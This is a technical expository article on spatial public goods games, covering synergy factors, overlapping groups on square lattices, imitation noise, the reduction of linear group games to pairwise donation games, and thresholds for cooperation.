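# Public goods games on structured populations: overlapping groups, the synergy factor and the comparison with pairwise dilemmas

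## The game, the lattice and the imitation rule

A public goods game models a group whose members can jointly produce something that benefits all of them, including those who contribute nothing. Each player contributes either a fixed amount to a common pool or nothing. The pool is then multiplied by some factor and split equally among all members. Economists run the game in laboratories with real money. In a typical case from Hauert (2005), *Public goods games*, six people receive $10 each, the experimenter triples whatever they put into the pool, and everyone gets a sixth of the result. If all six put in their full $10, each ends up with $30. Yet every dollar invested returns only 50 cents to the investor, so each player does better by keeping the money. Hauert counts alarm calls and group defence among animals, health insurance and public transport as interactions of the same kind.

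In the evolutionary version of the game, players don't reason about their choices. Each player is either a cooperator, who contributes to the pool, or a defector, who does not, and occasionally copies someone who earns more. If groups form at random, this copying eliminates cooperators unless the factor that multiplies the pool is very large. On a lattice or network, where each player has fixed neighbours and plays in several groups at once, cooperators can survive at smaller factors. The main questions in this field are how that happens and whether a group game is more than a set of two-player games.

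The idea began in 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May put players of the prisoner's dilemma on a grid. In this two-player game, each player earns more by defecting, though both would be better off if both cooperated. On the grid, cooperators survived by forming clusters. Group games followed. Szabó and Hauert's *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* (2002) placed a five-player game on a square lattice, and Hauert and Szabó's *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries* (2003) compared several lattices and group sizes.

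### Payoffs in a single group

Let G be the number of players in the group and n the number of cooperators among them. Each cooperator pays a contribution cost c. The synergy factor r is the number that multiplies the pool, so the pool is worth rcn and each member's share is rcn/G. The payoffs are:

- cooperator: rcn/G − c
- defector: rcn/G

In a group of five with r = 3, c = 1 and three cooperators, the pool holds 3 units and grows to 9, so each player receives 1.8. Each of the two defectors nets the full 1.8, while each cooperator nets 0.8 because they contributed 1.

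Suppose that one of the three stops paying. The pool now holds 2 units and grows to 6, and the share falls to 1.2. The player who stopped has gone from 0.8 to 1.2, a gain of 0.4. Everyone else has lost 0.6, and the group's total earnings have dropped from 6 to 4. The same comparison works at every composition of the group:

| Cooperators in the group (n) | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
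|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | – |

A cooperator who stops contributing moves up one row and one column to the right, and always gains c(1 − r/G), which is 0.4 here. The ratio r/G, called the normalised synergy factor, is the amount a contributor gets back from that game per unit contributed. Here it is 0.6, so a cooperator who contributes 1 gets 0.6 back, and the other four players receive 2.4 in total.

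The game is a social dilemma when r lies between 1 and G. When r is above 1, each member of a group of cooperators earns (r − 1)c, while members of a group of defectors earn nothing. But when r is below G, a player gets back less from its own contribution than it puts in. Once r exceeds G, it gets back more, so a player who cares only about its own earnings should cooperate.

Hauert and Szabó point out that even when r exceeds G, a defector still earns exactly c more than a cooperator *in the same group*, because both receive the same share and only the cooperator has contributed. A player can therefore raise its own payoff by switching to cooperation and still earn less than a defector in the same group. Evolutionary models compare payoffs between players, so their results depend heavily on whether the two players draw their payoffs from the same group.

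### Random groups and the threshold at r = G

A well-mixed population is one without spatial structure, in which chance alone decides who plays with whom. Suppose that a fraction x of a very large population cooperates. Whatever a player's own strategy, the other G − 1 members of its group include (G − 1)x cooperators on average. A cooperator's group has one contribution more, namely the cooperator's own. The average payoffs are then:

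- cooperator: (rc/G)[(G − 1)x + 1] − c
- defector: (rc/G)(G − 1)x

The difference is c(r/G − 1), which does not depend on x. The standard description of how such a population changes is the replicator equation. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, a review by Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), gives the rate of change of x as x(1 − x) times the difference in average payoff. Cooperators therefore die out when r is below G and take over when r is above G. No value of r gives a stable mixture.

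The simulations in *Cooperation in regular lattices* (Flores, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) gave the same result. They kept the group size fixed but drew new fellow members for each player from the whole population at every step. Cooperators survived only when r was above G, and the population always ended with a single strategy.

Some papers nevertheless state that cooperators can never survive in a well-mixed population, whatever r is. One is *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (Takiguchi and Nemoto, 2026), whose algebra is correct. Its result and the r = G threshold assume different kinds of random mixing. In Takiguchi and Nemoto's calculation, the cooperator and the defector who compare payoffs each belong to the other's group, and only the remaining G − 2 places are filled at random. Both groups then contain the same expected number of cooperators, so both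 players receive the same expected share, and the cooperator's expected payoff is lower by c at any r. Flores and colleagues also tried this arrangement, for players who receive their payoff from a single group, and cooperators died out even above r = G. Papers that measure the benefit of spatial structure against the well-mixed case usually use r = G as the baseline, which assumes that the two players' groups are drawn independently.

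### Five overlapping groups on a square lattice

Each player permanently occupies one site on a square lattice and has four neighbours, to the north, east, south and west. Programs normally join opposite edges of the lattice so that no player is at a border. Each player is the centre of a group of five, made up of itself and its neighbours, and also belongs to the four groups centred on those neighbours, which makes five groups in total. On other regular lattices, a player with k neighbours belongs to k + 1 groups, each of size G = k + 1. The square lattice remains the common starting point in recent work, including *LMFPPO-UBP* (2026), which adds punishment and machine learning to the game, and *Cooperation in public goods game on square lattices with agents changing interaction groups* (2025).

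A player's five groups include players beyond its four neighbours. In *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein (2002) simulated what they believed to be the first "true" five-person game on a lattice, and counted twelve others that each player meets. The player shares two groups with each of its four neighbours and with each of the four players diagonally next to it, and one group with each of the four players two steps away in a straight line. Its payoff therefore depends on the strategies of thirteen players, including its own.

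Models differ in which of the five groups count towards a player's payoff. In the focal version, only the group centred on the player counts, while in the overlapping version, which is standard, all five do. Szabó and Hauert acknowledged in 2002 that a rigorous spatial game would add up the payoffs from five games, but they used one because it made the simulations faster and the approximate mathematics easier. They expected this to change the results only slightly, which does not always hold. When Flores and colleagues ran both versions on the square lattice with almost no noise, at r = 4, cooperators died out in the focal version and settled at about 54 per cent of the population in the overlapping one.

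Part of the reason is how a cooperator's contributions change its payoff relative to that of the neighbour with whom it compares itself. In the focal version, contributing c adds rc/G to both payoffs, which leaves the cooperator c worse off relative to the neighbour, whatever the value of r. In the overlapping version, the cooperator pays 5c and gets back a share from all five of its groups, while the neighbour belongs to only two of them. The cooperator therefore receives three more shares of its own contributions than the neighbour does. These are worth 3rc/5, which exceeds the 5c it paid once r passes 25/3, or about 8.3.

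That figure is still well above G = 5, so a cooperator at r = 3 or 4 cannot outearn a neighbouring defector through its own contributions alone in either version. It must also gain more from other cooperators than the defector does.

On a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, the cooperators can earn more than the defectors they face. Let r = 3 and c = 1. In the focal version, a cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours, so its group contains four cooperators and it earns 1.4. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour and earns 0.6. In the overlapping version, the cooperator earns 5.8 over its five games and the defector earns 4.2. Under random mixing, cooperators would die out at this value of r.

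*Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) describes this advantage of clustering as protection for the cooperators inside a compact cluster. But a single defector in the middle of a large block of cooperators earns 2.4 in the focal version, against 1.4 for each of its neighbours. Cooperators can advance along a flat front and lose ground around a lone defector at the same value of r, so the payoffs for one arrangement do not determine the outcome for the whole lattice.

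### One step of a simulation

To find out how the lattice ends up, researchers simulate it. Most runs begin with cooperators and defectors scattered at random in equal numbers, though Hauert and Szabó started with 80 per cent cooperators, to offset the advantage that defectors have before any clusters exist. The program then repeats a short routine:

1. Pick a player x at random and work out its payoff, Πx, from its own group or from all five.
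2. Pick one of x's neighbours, y, at random and work out Πy in the same way.
3. Let x adopt y's strategy with a probability that depends on the difference between the payoffs.

The usual choice for the probability is the Fermi function, which physicists know from the statistics of electrons:

probability that x copies y = 1 / (1 + exp[(Πx − Πy)/K])

K is the noise in the imitation rule. If the two payoffs are equal, x copies y with probability one half at any K. As K approaches zero, x copies y if y earns more and keeps its own strategy if y earns less. As K becomes very large, the probability of copying approaches one half whatever the payoffs are.

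In the border example, the defector earns 0.6 and the cooperator opposite earns 1.4. At K = 0.5, a defector who compares itself with that cooperator copies it with a probability of 83 per cent, and a cooperator who compares itself with the defector copies it with a probability of 17 per cent. At K = 0.1, the cooperator copies the lower-earning defector about three times in ten thousand. At K = 10, the two probabilities are 52 and 48 per cent, so payoffs barely affect imitation.

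In the overlapping version, a player's payoff depends on players up to two steps away, but it can copy only its four neighbours. Strategies therefore spread only between neighbours, which keeps clusters together.

One Monte Carlo step repeats the routine as many times as there are players, so each player has one chance to change on average. Perc and colleagues recommend square lattices with 200 to 1,600 sites per side and runs of ten thousand to a million steps before measuring the fraction of cooperators. They also warn against updating all players at once, which can produce spurious results when K is near zero.

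A run can end with cooperators taking over the whole lattice, with defectors taking over, or with the two coexisting in shifting clusters while the overall fraction of cooperators stays roughly constant. Takiguchi and Nemoto use the common labels C, D and C + D for these phases. The first two are final because players only copy a strategy that a neighbour already has, so a strategy that disappears cannot return. Coexistence can last, but on a small lattice chance can eliminate a strategy that would have persisted on a larger one, which is why simulations use lattices with hundreds of thousands of sites.

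As r rises, the population usually goes from only defectors to coexistence to only cooperators. There are therefore two thresholds to report, the value of r above which cooperators survive and the higher value above which defectors vanish. When a paper gives a single threshold for cooperation, it is generally the lower one.

### Cost, noise and differences between papers

The contribution cost c multiplies every term of both payoffs, so doubling c doubles all payoffs and the differences between them. The Fermi function depends only on the payoff difference divided by K, so doubling c has the same effect as halving K. In general, as Flores and colleagues note, a game with cost c and noise K behaves on a given lattice like a game with cost 1 and noise K/c.

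Nearly everyone sets c = 1 for this reason, which leaves r and K as the two quantities to vary on a fixed lattice. But when translating a pairwise prisoner's dilemma into a group game, the matching value of c depends on the group size G, so holding c at 1 makes the effective noise differ between lattices with different G.

Papers also differ in other conventions that alter the effective noise in the same way, such as whether a player's payoff is the sum or the average over its games, and whether K is multiplied by G inside the Fermi function. At the straight border with r = 3 and K = 0.5, the summed payoffs in the overlapping version differ by 1.6, and the defector copies the cooperator with a probability of 96 per cent. If the payoffs are averaged over the five games, the difference is 0.32 and the probability is 65 per cent. Summing the payoffs and replacing K with GK also gives 65 per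 cent, because both changes divide the exponent in the Fermi function by five.

In *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009) used another variant. They left K undivided in the formula and divided both r and K by G when they reported results.

| Work | Payoff that players compare | Treatment of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Szabó and Hauert | Own group only | K, plus a fixed cost of changing strategy |
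| Hauert and Szabó | Average over games played | No K; chance of copying proportional to the payoff difference, and players never copy a worse earner |
| Szolnoki and colleagues | Sum over all groups | K in the formula, K/G in the results |
| Perc and colleagues (2013) | Sum over all groups | GK in the formula |
| Flores and colleagues | Own group, or sum over all groups | K |
| Takiguchi and Nemoto | Own group only | K |

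A noise of 0.1 can mean different things in different papers. Szolnoki and colleagues plot results for groups of five at K/G = 0.1, which is K = 0.5. Flores and colleagues use K = 0.1 for the same game with the same summed payoffs, which is one fifth as much noise. The effect of the synergy factor also depends on group size. At r = 3, contributors get back 60 per cent of their own contribution in a group of five but only 33 per cent in a group of nine, so comparisons between lattices usually use r/G. Thresholds from different papers can be compared only once r, K, c and the rule for adding up payoffs follow the same conventions.

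## Payoff calculations: group games rewritten as pairwise games

A public goods game pays everyone out of one pool. The standard version can be rewritten, for a group of any size, as a set of two-player games that give each member exactly the same payoff as the group game. This works because each contribution adds the same amount to everyone's share, and it fails when contributions add different amounts. On a lattice with overlapping groups, the two-player games also connect players who are not neighbours, which changes who earns more at the edge of a cluster.

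### Splitting one group into pairs

The two-player game is the donation game, a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator gives up γ to provide the other player with a larger benefit, β. A defector gives up nothing and provides nothing. Two cooperators therefore earn β − γ each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses γ and the defector gains β.

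Suppose that every member of a group of G players plays this game once with each of the other G − 1 members, and that n of the players are cooperators. A cooperator receives β from each of the other n − 1 cooperators and pays γ in all G − 1 games. A defector receives β from all n cooperators and pays nothing. The totals are:

- cooperator: (n − 1)β − (G − 1)γ
- defector: nβ

Hauert and Szabó set these totals equal to the payoffs in a public goods game, which are rcn/G − c for a cooperator and rcn/G for a defector. The defector's payoff gives β immediately, because nβ equals rcn/G for every n only if β = rc/G. Putting this into the cooperator's payoff leaves (G − 1)γ = c − rc/G. The result is:

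- β = rc/G
- γ = (G − r)c / (G(G − 1))

When a cooperator contributes c to the pool, each other member's share grows by rc/G, which is the benefit β. The cooperator's own share grows by the same amount, so its net cost is c − rc/G. The transformation divides this net cost evenly among the G − 1 partners, giving a cost γ per pairwise game. In a group of five with r = 3 and c = 1, β is 0.6 and γ is 0.1. A cooperator's total cost over its four games is 0.4, which equals what a player in the group gains by ceasing to contribute.

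Hauert and Szabó also point out that the public goods game is a social dilemma for the same values of r that make the pairwise game a prisoner's dilemma, namely 1 < r < G. The benefit β exceeds the cost γ exactly when r is above 1, and γ is positive exactly when r is below G. When r exceeds G, γ is negative and a cooperator gains from its own contribution.

The rewriting also works when players can contribute any amount rather than all or nothing, as McAvoy and Hauert (2015) show in *Structure coefficients and strategy selection in multiplayer games*. Each partner still receives a fixed fraction of the contribution, and the contributor's net cost still divides evenly among the pairs.

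Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, derived the same reduction with averages instead of sums, which only multiplies β and γ by G − 1. They remark that the resulting two-player game is not itself a public goods game. That is true if the contribution is fixed at 1. If the contribution can change, a two-player public goods game with contribution β + γ and synergy factor 2β/(β + γ) has the right payoffs. For the group of five above, the contribution is 0.7 and the synergy factor is about 1.71, so half of the multiplied contribution is 0.6 and the contributor's net cost is 0.1.

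### A three-player example and a claim about it

The 2013 review by Perc and colleagues contradicts this. It describes three microbes, some of which produce a chemical that benefits all three. Each microbe receives r times the fraction of producers, and each producer pays a cost of 1, so this is the linear public goods game with G = 3 and c = 1. According to the caption of the review's first figure, the payoffs "cannot be generated by means of pairwise interactions". The accompanying text adds the assumption that a player's payoffs from separate games add up.

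Checking the claim takes only a few lines. Any two-player game with two strategies has four payoffs. Let a cooperator earn R against a cooperator and S against a defector, and let a defector earn T against a cooperator and P against a defector. In a group of three, each player plays two such games, so the pairwise payoffs must match the group payoffs in six cases:

| Cooperators among the other two | Cooperator: pairs | Cooperator: group | Defector: pairs | Defector: group |
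|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2S | r/3 − 1 | 2P | 0 |
| 1 | R + S | 2r/3 − 1 | T + P | r/3 |
| 2 | 2R | r − 1 | 2T | 2r/3 |

The top and bottom rows determine all four payoffs: S = (r − 3)/6, R = (r − 1)/2, P = 0 and T = r/3. The middle row is therefore a test, because no values are left to adjust. Its entries match R + S = (4r − 6)/6 = 2r/3 − 1 and T + P = r/3 for every value of r.

Pairwise interactions therefore generate these payoffs, and Hauert and Szabó's formulas give the same four numbers. When r = 2.4, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. A cooperator with one cooperating and one defecting partner receives 0.8 and loses 0.1 twice, which leaves 0.6. In the public goods game, it receives a share of 1.6 and contributes 1, which also leaves 0.6.

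The review correctly states that group interactions in general do not reduce to sums of pairwise ones, but the caption is wrong about its example. The review allows the microbes' benefit and cost functions to take any shape, and for most shapes the middle row does not match. It does match for the straight-line functions used in the caption.

One natural pairwise version fails. Suppose that each pair of microbes plays a two-player public goods game with the same r and the same contribution of 1. At r = 2.4, a cooperator with one cooperating and one defecting partner earns 1.6 over its two games, or 0.8 on average, and neither figure matches the 0.6 it earns in the group game. But this failure does not rule out other pairwise games. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026), a review of when group effects reduce to pairwise ones, raises this objection to a well-known study by Guo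 and colleagues. They claimed that pairwise games could not reproduce the coexistence of strategies they reported on any network, but they had compared it with only one pairwise model.

### When contributions add different amounts

The three-player test succeeds because each additional cooperator raises everyone's share by the same rc/G. Chalub and Souza state the necessary condition that each strategy's payoff must be linear in the number of cooperating partners. With three players, the payoff with one cooperating partner must therefore be halfway between the payoffs with none and with two.

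The condition is also sufficient. A straight line is set by two numbers, its starting value and its step, and the pairwise game has two payoffs for each strategy, just enough to match them. McAvoy and Hauert proved a more general result for games with two strategies. If the payoffs follow a polynomial of degree m in the number of cooperators, the game splits into games with at most m + 1 players, but not into games that all have fewer. A straight line has degree 1, so two players are enough. If the pool grows with the square of the number of contributors, the game splits into games with two and three players but not into pairs alone.

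With r = 2.4 and c = 1 unchanged, the three-player game is no longer equivalent to pairwise games if the good needs at least two contributors, so that a single contribution is lost. *Evolutionary multiplayer games on graphs with edge diversity* (2018) gives threshold games of this kind as one reason to study multiplayer games separately.

| Cooperators among the other two | Linear: cooperator | Linear: defector | Threshold: cooperator | Threshold: defector |
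|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

In the linear game, both middle values are halfway between their neighbours in the column. In the threshold game, the halfway values would be 0.2 for a cooperator and 0.8 for a defector, but in the middle row a cooperator earns 0.6 and a defector earns 0. No choice of R, S, T and P can therefore reproduce the threshold game's payoffs.

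The incentives differ too. In the linear game, contributing lowers a player's payoff by 0.2 whatever the others do. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) describes this as a generalisation of a property of the donation game, "equal gains from switching". In the threshold game, contributing changes a player's payoff by −1 if nobody else contributes, by +0.6 if one other player does and by −0.2 if both do. A player gains by contributing only when their contribution completes the pair, so the gain changes sign twice as the number of other contributors rises. No set of pairwise games can reproduce this, because the gain from contributing in them changes by the same amount with each additional cooperating partner and so can change sign only once.

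Suppose that groups of three form at random and that a fraction x of players cooperate. In the threshold game, the average gain from cooperating is −1 + 3.2x − 2.4x², which is zero at x = 1/2 and x = 5/6 and positive in between. Under the replicator equation, cooperators die out if they start below 1/2 of the population and settle at 5/6 if they start above 1/2. In the linear game with the same r, they die out from any mixed starting point. A pairwise game in a well-mixed population can have at most one equilibrium with both strategies present, because its average gain is linear in x.

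Hauert and McAvoy show that a defector earns c more than a cooperator in the same group, however the return depends on the number of contributors. In the threshold game with two contributors, for example, the cooperators earn 0.6 each and the defector earns 1.6. The shape of the return can therefore affect imitation only when players compare themselves with someone whose payoff comes from other groups, as on a lattice.

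Some nonlinear games differ less sharply from the linear game than a threshold game does. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* considers group games in which each additional contributor adds δ times as much as the one before. If δ is 0.5 and the first contributor adds 1 to everyone's share, the second adds 0.5 and the third 0.25. The game is linear only when δ = 1. McAvoy and Hauert add a bonus to the linear game that players receive only if everybody contributes. Even a tiny bonus makes it impossible to split the game into smaller ones, because the bonus depends on the choices of all the players together.

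Nonlinear returns matter because linear ones may be rare outside the laboratory. Hauert and McAvoy cite Archetti and Scheuring as observing that the only linear public goods reported were artificial ones in behavioural experiments. Hauert and McAvoy's own examples of nonlinear goods include the enzymes with which yeast breaks down sugar, cooperative hunting, and growth factors in tumours. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models*, a review of cooperation among cancer cells, reports that Archetti and Scheuring also argue that sums of pairwise games cannot even approximate multiplayer games. This objection is serious for nonlinear returns, but it does not apply to the linear game that the review presents as the simplest multiplayer case, where the sum of pairwise games is exact. The lattice calculations that follow all use linear returns. Mathematical results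 for nonlinear returns also exist, mostly in the limit where payoffs have little influence on imitation.

### The focal version is a donation game between neighbours

In the focal version, a player's group game reduces to pairwise games with its k neighbours. A cooperator with m cooperating neighbours earns mβ − kγ, and a defector with the same number earns mβ. Every player on the lattice therefore earns the sum of its payoffs from k donation games, one with each neighbour.

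On the flat front from the earlier example, with r = 3 and c = 1, the cooperator earns 3 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 and the defector facing it earns 0.6. Both payoffs are the same as under the group formula.

The focal public goods game and the matching donation game give identical payoffs for every arrangement of strategies, and the Fermi function uses only the two players' payoffs and K. So if a program runs both games with the same starting lattice and the same random numbers, it produces the same sequence of strategy changes in each, and any measurement of cooperation gives the same result.

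Flores and colleagues use a slightly different translation, in which each player also plays a game with itself. The benefit is again rc/G, but the cost is now c/G, so β/γ equals r. With r = 3 and G = 5, β is 0.6 and γ is 0.2. The cooperator on the flat front receives the benefit from three neighbours and from itself and pays the cost five times, so its payoff is 2.4 − 1 = 1.4. Payoffs are the same in both translations, but β/γ is 3 with self-play and 6 without it. Anyone comparing published thresholds for pairwise games has to check which convention each paper uses.

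The translation doesn't work for every prisoner's dilemma. Many lattice studies use a "weak" version in which R = 1, T = b > 1 and S = P = 0. Flores and colleagues note that this game has no counterpart among the focal public goods games, because the contribution would have to be zero. In a donation game, a player saves the same γ by defecting against a cooperator or a defector. In the weak version, defecting gains b − 1 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector. A difference between the results of a public goods simulation and one that uses the weak dilemma may therefore come from the choice of dilemma rather than from group interaction.

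### The overlapping version has twelve partners

When payoffs from all five groups count, two players play one donation game for every group they share. Two neighbours share the two groups centred on them, plus one group centred on each neighbour they have in common. Players who are not neighbours share only the groups centred on their common neighbours.

On the square lattice, nearest neighbours have no neighbour in common, but they share two groups, one centred on each of them. Diagonal players have two common neighbours and share the two groups centred on those neighbours. Players two steps apart in a straight line have one common neighbour and share one group. These are the numbers of shared groups counted earlier, which Flores and colleagues call weights. A player has weight 5 in its own payoff because it contributes to all five of its groups.

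| Partners | Number of partners | Games with each | Games in total | Can the player copy them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 4 | 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Diagonal players | 4 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Two steps away in a straight line | 4 | 1 | 4 | No |
| All | 12 | – | 20 | Only 4 of them |

The total of 20 is what five groups with four other members each should give. Let N₂ be the number of cooperators among the eight partners with weight 2, and N₁ the number among the four partners with weight 1. Flores and colleagues' payoffs are then:

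- cooperator: (rc/5)(5 + 2N₂ + N₁) − 5c
- defector: (rc/5)(2N₂ + N₁)

In pairwise terms, the cooperator earns (2N₂ + N₁)β − 20γ and the defector earns (2N₂ + N₁)β, with the same β and γ as in a single group of five. Each player plays 12 of its 20 games, or 60 per cent, with players it cannot copy.

The distribution of games depends on the lattice as well as on the group size. The kagome lattice consists of triangles that meet at their corners. Each player again has four neighbours, but any two neighbours now have one neighbour in common. Two neighbours therefore share three groups, and each player also shares one group with each of eight players further away. That also makes 20 games with 12 partners, but now 12 of the games are with neighbours, whom the player can copy. In the focal version, each player on either lattice plays one game with each of its four neighbours, so the number of games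 doesn't distinguish the lattices. Simulations do find that overlap affects the two lattices differently.

McAvoy and Hauert seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the square lattice. They write that the linear game cannot be reduced to two-player games there, because they allow only neighbours to play each other. In a group centred on one player, the four outer members are not neighbours of one another, so the six games among them are forbidden. They show that the central player can still produce the right payoffs by starting a two-player game with each outer member and a three-player game with each pair of outer members.

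In McAvoy and Hauert's formulas, those three-player games are themselves sums of donation games, one between each pair of members. Every pair of outer members appears together in one three-player game, which supplies the missing game between them. But the centre meets each outer member in three of these games, two more than it should. The separate two-player games have the payoffs of two donation games with the sign reversed, so they cancel the surplus. The two results therefore agree about payoffs, but they differ over whether players who share a group but no direct connection count as playing each other.

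Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the difference between group play and pairwise play on lattices to the indirect connections between members of the same group. Perc and colleagues take the difference as evidence that group interactions are more than the sum of the corresponding pairwise ones. With linear returns, the payoffs *are* a sum of pairwise ones, but the sum includes eight partners missing from the usual pairwise comparison, where a player plays only its four nearest neighbours. Wang and Su (2026) likewise note in *Public goods games on any population structure* that players in overlapping groups interact with the neighbours of their neighbours, while players in pairwise games meet only their own neighbours. The difference between the two simulations therefore comes from who plays whom, how often, and how large the payoffs are relative to the noise, not from a payoff that only a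 whole group could produce.

The rewriting also works on irregular networks, the subject of Wang and Su's paper, but β and γ then vary from group to group. Suppose that r = 3 and c = 1, and that a player has a single neighbour, who has nine neighbours in total. The player's own group has only two members, so β is 1.5 and γ is −0.5, and the player gets back more than it contributes. In the neighbour's group of ten, β is 0.3 and γ is about 0.08. The same player can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in one of its groups and no dilemma in another.

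### Who earns more at the edge of a cluster

Strategies spread when players copy neighbours who earn more, so the effect of overlap is easiest to see where a cooperator and a defector stand side by side. Suppose that a fraction p of the cooperator's games and a fraction q of the defector's games are with cooperators. Per game, the cooperator earns pβ − γ on average and the defector earns qβ. The cooperator therefore earns more when p − q is greater than γ/β. For groups of five, this condition becomes:

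r > 5 / (1 + 4(p − q))

The formula holds in both versions because the number of games cancels out. Overlap changes only the set of partners over which p and q are measured. If 1 + 4(p − q) is zero or negative, the cooperator cannot earn more than the defector at any r.

This section considers three shapes on the square lattice. The first is a flat front between a large block of cooperators and a large block of defectors. The second is a right-angled corner of a block of cooperators, where the corner cooperator faces a defector directly beside it. The third is a flat front with a one-site dent, where a defector has replaced one cooperator in the front row. The cooperator directly behind the dent is in a different position from the two cooperators beside the dent, so the dent needs two comparisons.

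On the flat front, three of the cooperator's four neighbours cooperate, as do two of its diagonal partners and three of the partners two steps away. In the overlapping version it therefore plays 2 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 3 = 13 games with cooperators. The defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour, two cooperating diagonal partners and one cooperating partner two steps away, so it plays 7. The other rows of the table follow from the same kind of count.

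| Position | Focal: games with cooperators (cooperator, defector) | Focal: cooperator earns more when r is above | Overlapping: games with cooperators (cooperator, defector) | Overlapping: cooperator earns more when r is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat front | 3 and 1 of 4 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 | 13 and 7 of 20 | 25/11 ≈ 2.27 |
| Corner | 2 and 1 of 4 | 5/2 = 2.5 | 8 and 5 of 20 | 25/8 ≈ 3.13 |
| Dent, from the cooperator behind it | 3 and 3 of 4 | 5 | 17 and 13 of 20 | 25/9 ≈ 2.78 |
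| Dent, from a cooperator beside it | 2 and 3 of 4 | never | 11 and 13 of 20 | 25/3 ≈ 8.33 |

These values are calculated from the payoff formulas and are not thresholds from simulations. The first three focal values match those in the appendix of Flores and colleagues, who give them as r/G = 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The overlapping values follow from their weights.

Overlap makes it harder for cooperators to advance. The required r rises from 1.67 to 2.27 at a flat front, and from 2.5 to 3.13 at a corner. On the square lattice, a cooperator and the defector next to it have no neighbours in common, so in the focal version their surroundings can differ sharply. At the flat front, 75 per cent of the cooperator's games are with cooperators, against 25 per cent of the defector's. With overlap, the two players share several partners and the figures are closer, at 65 and 35 per cent, so the cooperator's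 advantage per game shrinks while its cost per game stays the same.

Including more distant partners also helps to repair the dent. A defector in the dent has three cooperating neighbours, as does the cooperator behind it. In the focal version, the two players receive equal benefits from their neighbours, but the cooperator earns less because it pays the net cost of contributing, which falls to zero only when r reaches 5. In the overlapping version, the defector's more distant partners include several defectors beyond the front, while most of the cooperator's are deeper inside the block, so the cooperator earns more once r exceeds 2.78.

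Overlap makes it easier for cooperators to fill a gap left by one defector, but slightly harder to fill one left by two. When the gap widens to two sites, each defector in it has one fewer cooperating neighbour. In the focal version, a cooperator directly behind a defector then earns more than that defector if r exceeds 5/2. In the overlapping version, the threshold is still 25/9.

Flores and colleagues found that at r = 4, cooperators die out in the focal version but survive in the overlapping one when there is almost no noise. The table is consistent with this result. With overlap, cooperators earn more than defectors at a flat front, at a corner and behind a dent. In the focal version, the cooperator behind a one-site dent still earns less than the defector in it. Flores and colleagues attribute the extinction in the focal version to this kind of imbalance, because defectors on the square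 lattice invade clusters more often than the clusters expand.

However, the payoffs alone would not have predicted survival in the overlapping version. At r = 4, the defector in the dent earns 10.4 over its 20 games, the cooperator behind it 12.6 and each of the cooperators beside it 7.8. With almost no noise, the defector switches if it compares itself with the cooperator behind it, and each cooperator at the side switches if it compares itself with the defector. These three comparisons are equally likely, so they are twice as likely to widen the dent as to close it. Meanwhile, the rest of the front can advance and new corners can form, so the overall outcome can only be found by simulating the whole lattice.

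## Mathematical thresholds for cooperation

Payoffs at the edge of a cluster show who earns more in one arrangement of players, but a lattice passes through a vast number of arrangements. Mathematicians make the problem manageable by assuming weak selection, which means that payoffs only slightly affect whom players copy. Strategies then spread almost at random, so mathematicians can calculate how alike nearby players are and derive thresholds for r. On large regular lattices, the threshold depends on the rule players use to change strategy. Under the Fermi rule, which most simulations use, cooperators need r to exceed G, so the lattice gives them no advantage over random groups. Under death–birth, another common rule, a smaller r is enough, although overlapping groups raise the threshold.

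### The benchmark for a lone cooperator

The calculation starts with one cooperator among N − 1 defectors. A finite population eventually settles on one strategy, and the probability that it settles on cooperation is the cooperator's fixation probability. If payoffs had no effect, every player's strategy on a regular lattice would be equally likely to spread to everyone, so this probability would be 1/N. Selection favours cooperation when payoffs raise it above 1/N.

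On an irregular network, a strategy's chance of taking over depends on where it starts. In a star of ten players, a central hub is connected to nine leaves, and each leaf is connected only to the hub. If players copy a random neighbour, the hub's strategy takes over with probability 1/2 and each leaf's strategy with probability 1/18. The average over the ten positions is still 1/10, so models place the cooperator at random and keep the same benchmark.

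Cooperators can pass the benchmark and still lose most of the time. In a population of 400, the benchmark is 0.25 per cent, so selection favours a cooperator that takes over 0.3 per cent of the time. In lattice simulations, cooperators start out numerous and only have to survive, so the thresholds found there need not match the mathematical ones.

The strength of selection, δ, multiplies the payoffs and equals 1/K in the Fermi function, so weak selection means very noisy imitation. To check their theory, Wang and Su ran simulations with δ between 0.01 and 0.025, or K between 40 and 100. Payoffs have so little influence at this level of noise that they needed between a million and a billion runs for each setting.

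### How the death–birth rule makes second neighbours compete

Mathematical papers call the Fermi rule pairwise comparison because a player compares its payoff with that of one neighbour. Under the death–birth rule, a random player dies and a copy of one of its neighbours fills the empty site. Each neighbour's chance of being copied is proportional to its fitness, which is a constant plus a small multiple of its payoff, and the dead player's payoff has no effect.

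When a site becomes empty, the competitors for it are all its neighbours, so they are two steps from one another. On the square lattice, for example, the northern neighbour competes with the eastern one, which is diagonal to it, and with the southern one, which is two steps away in a straight line. Under pairwise comparison, the two competitors are next to each other.

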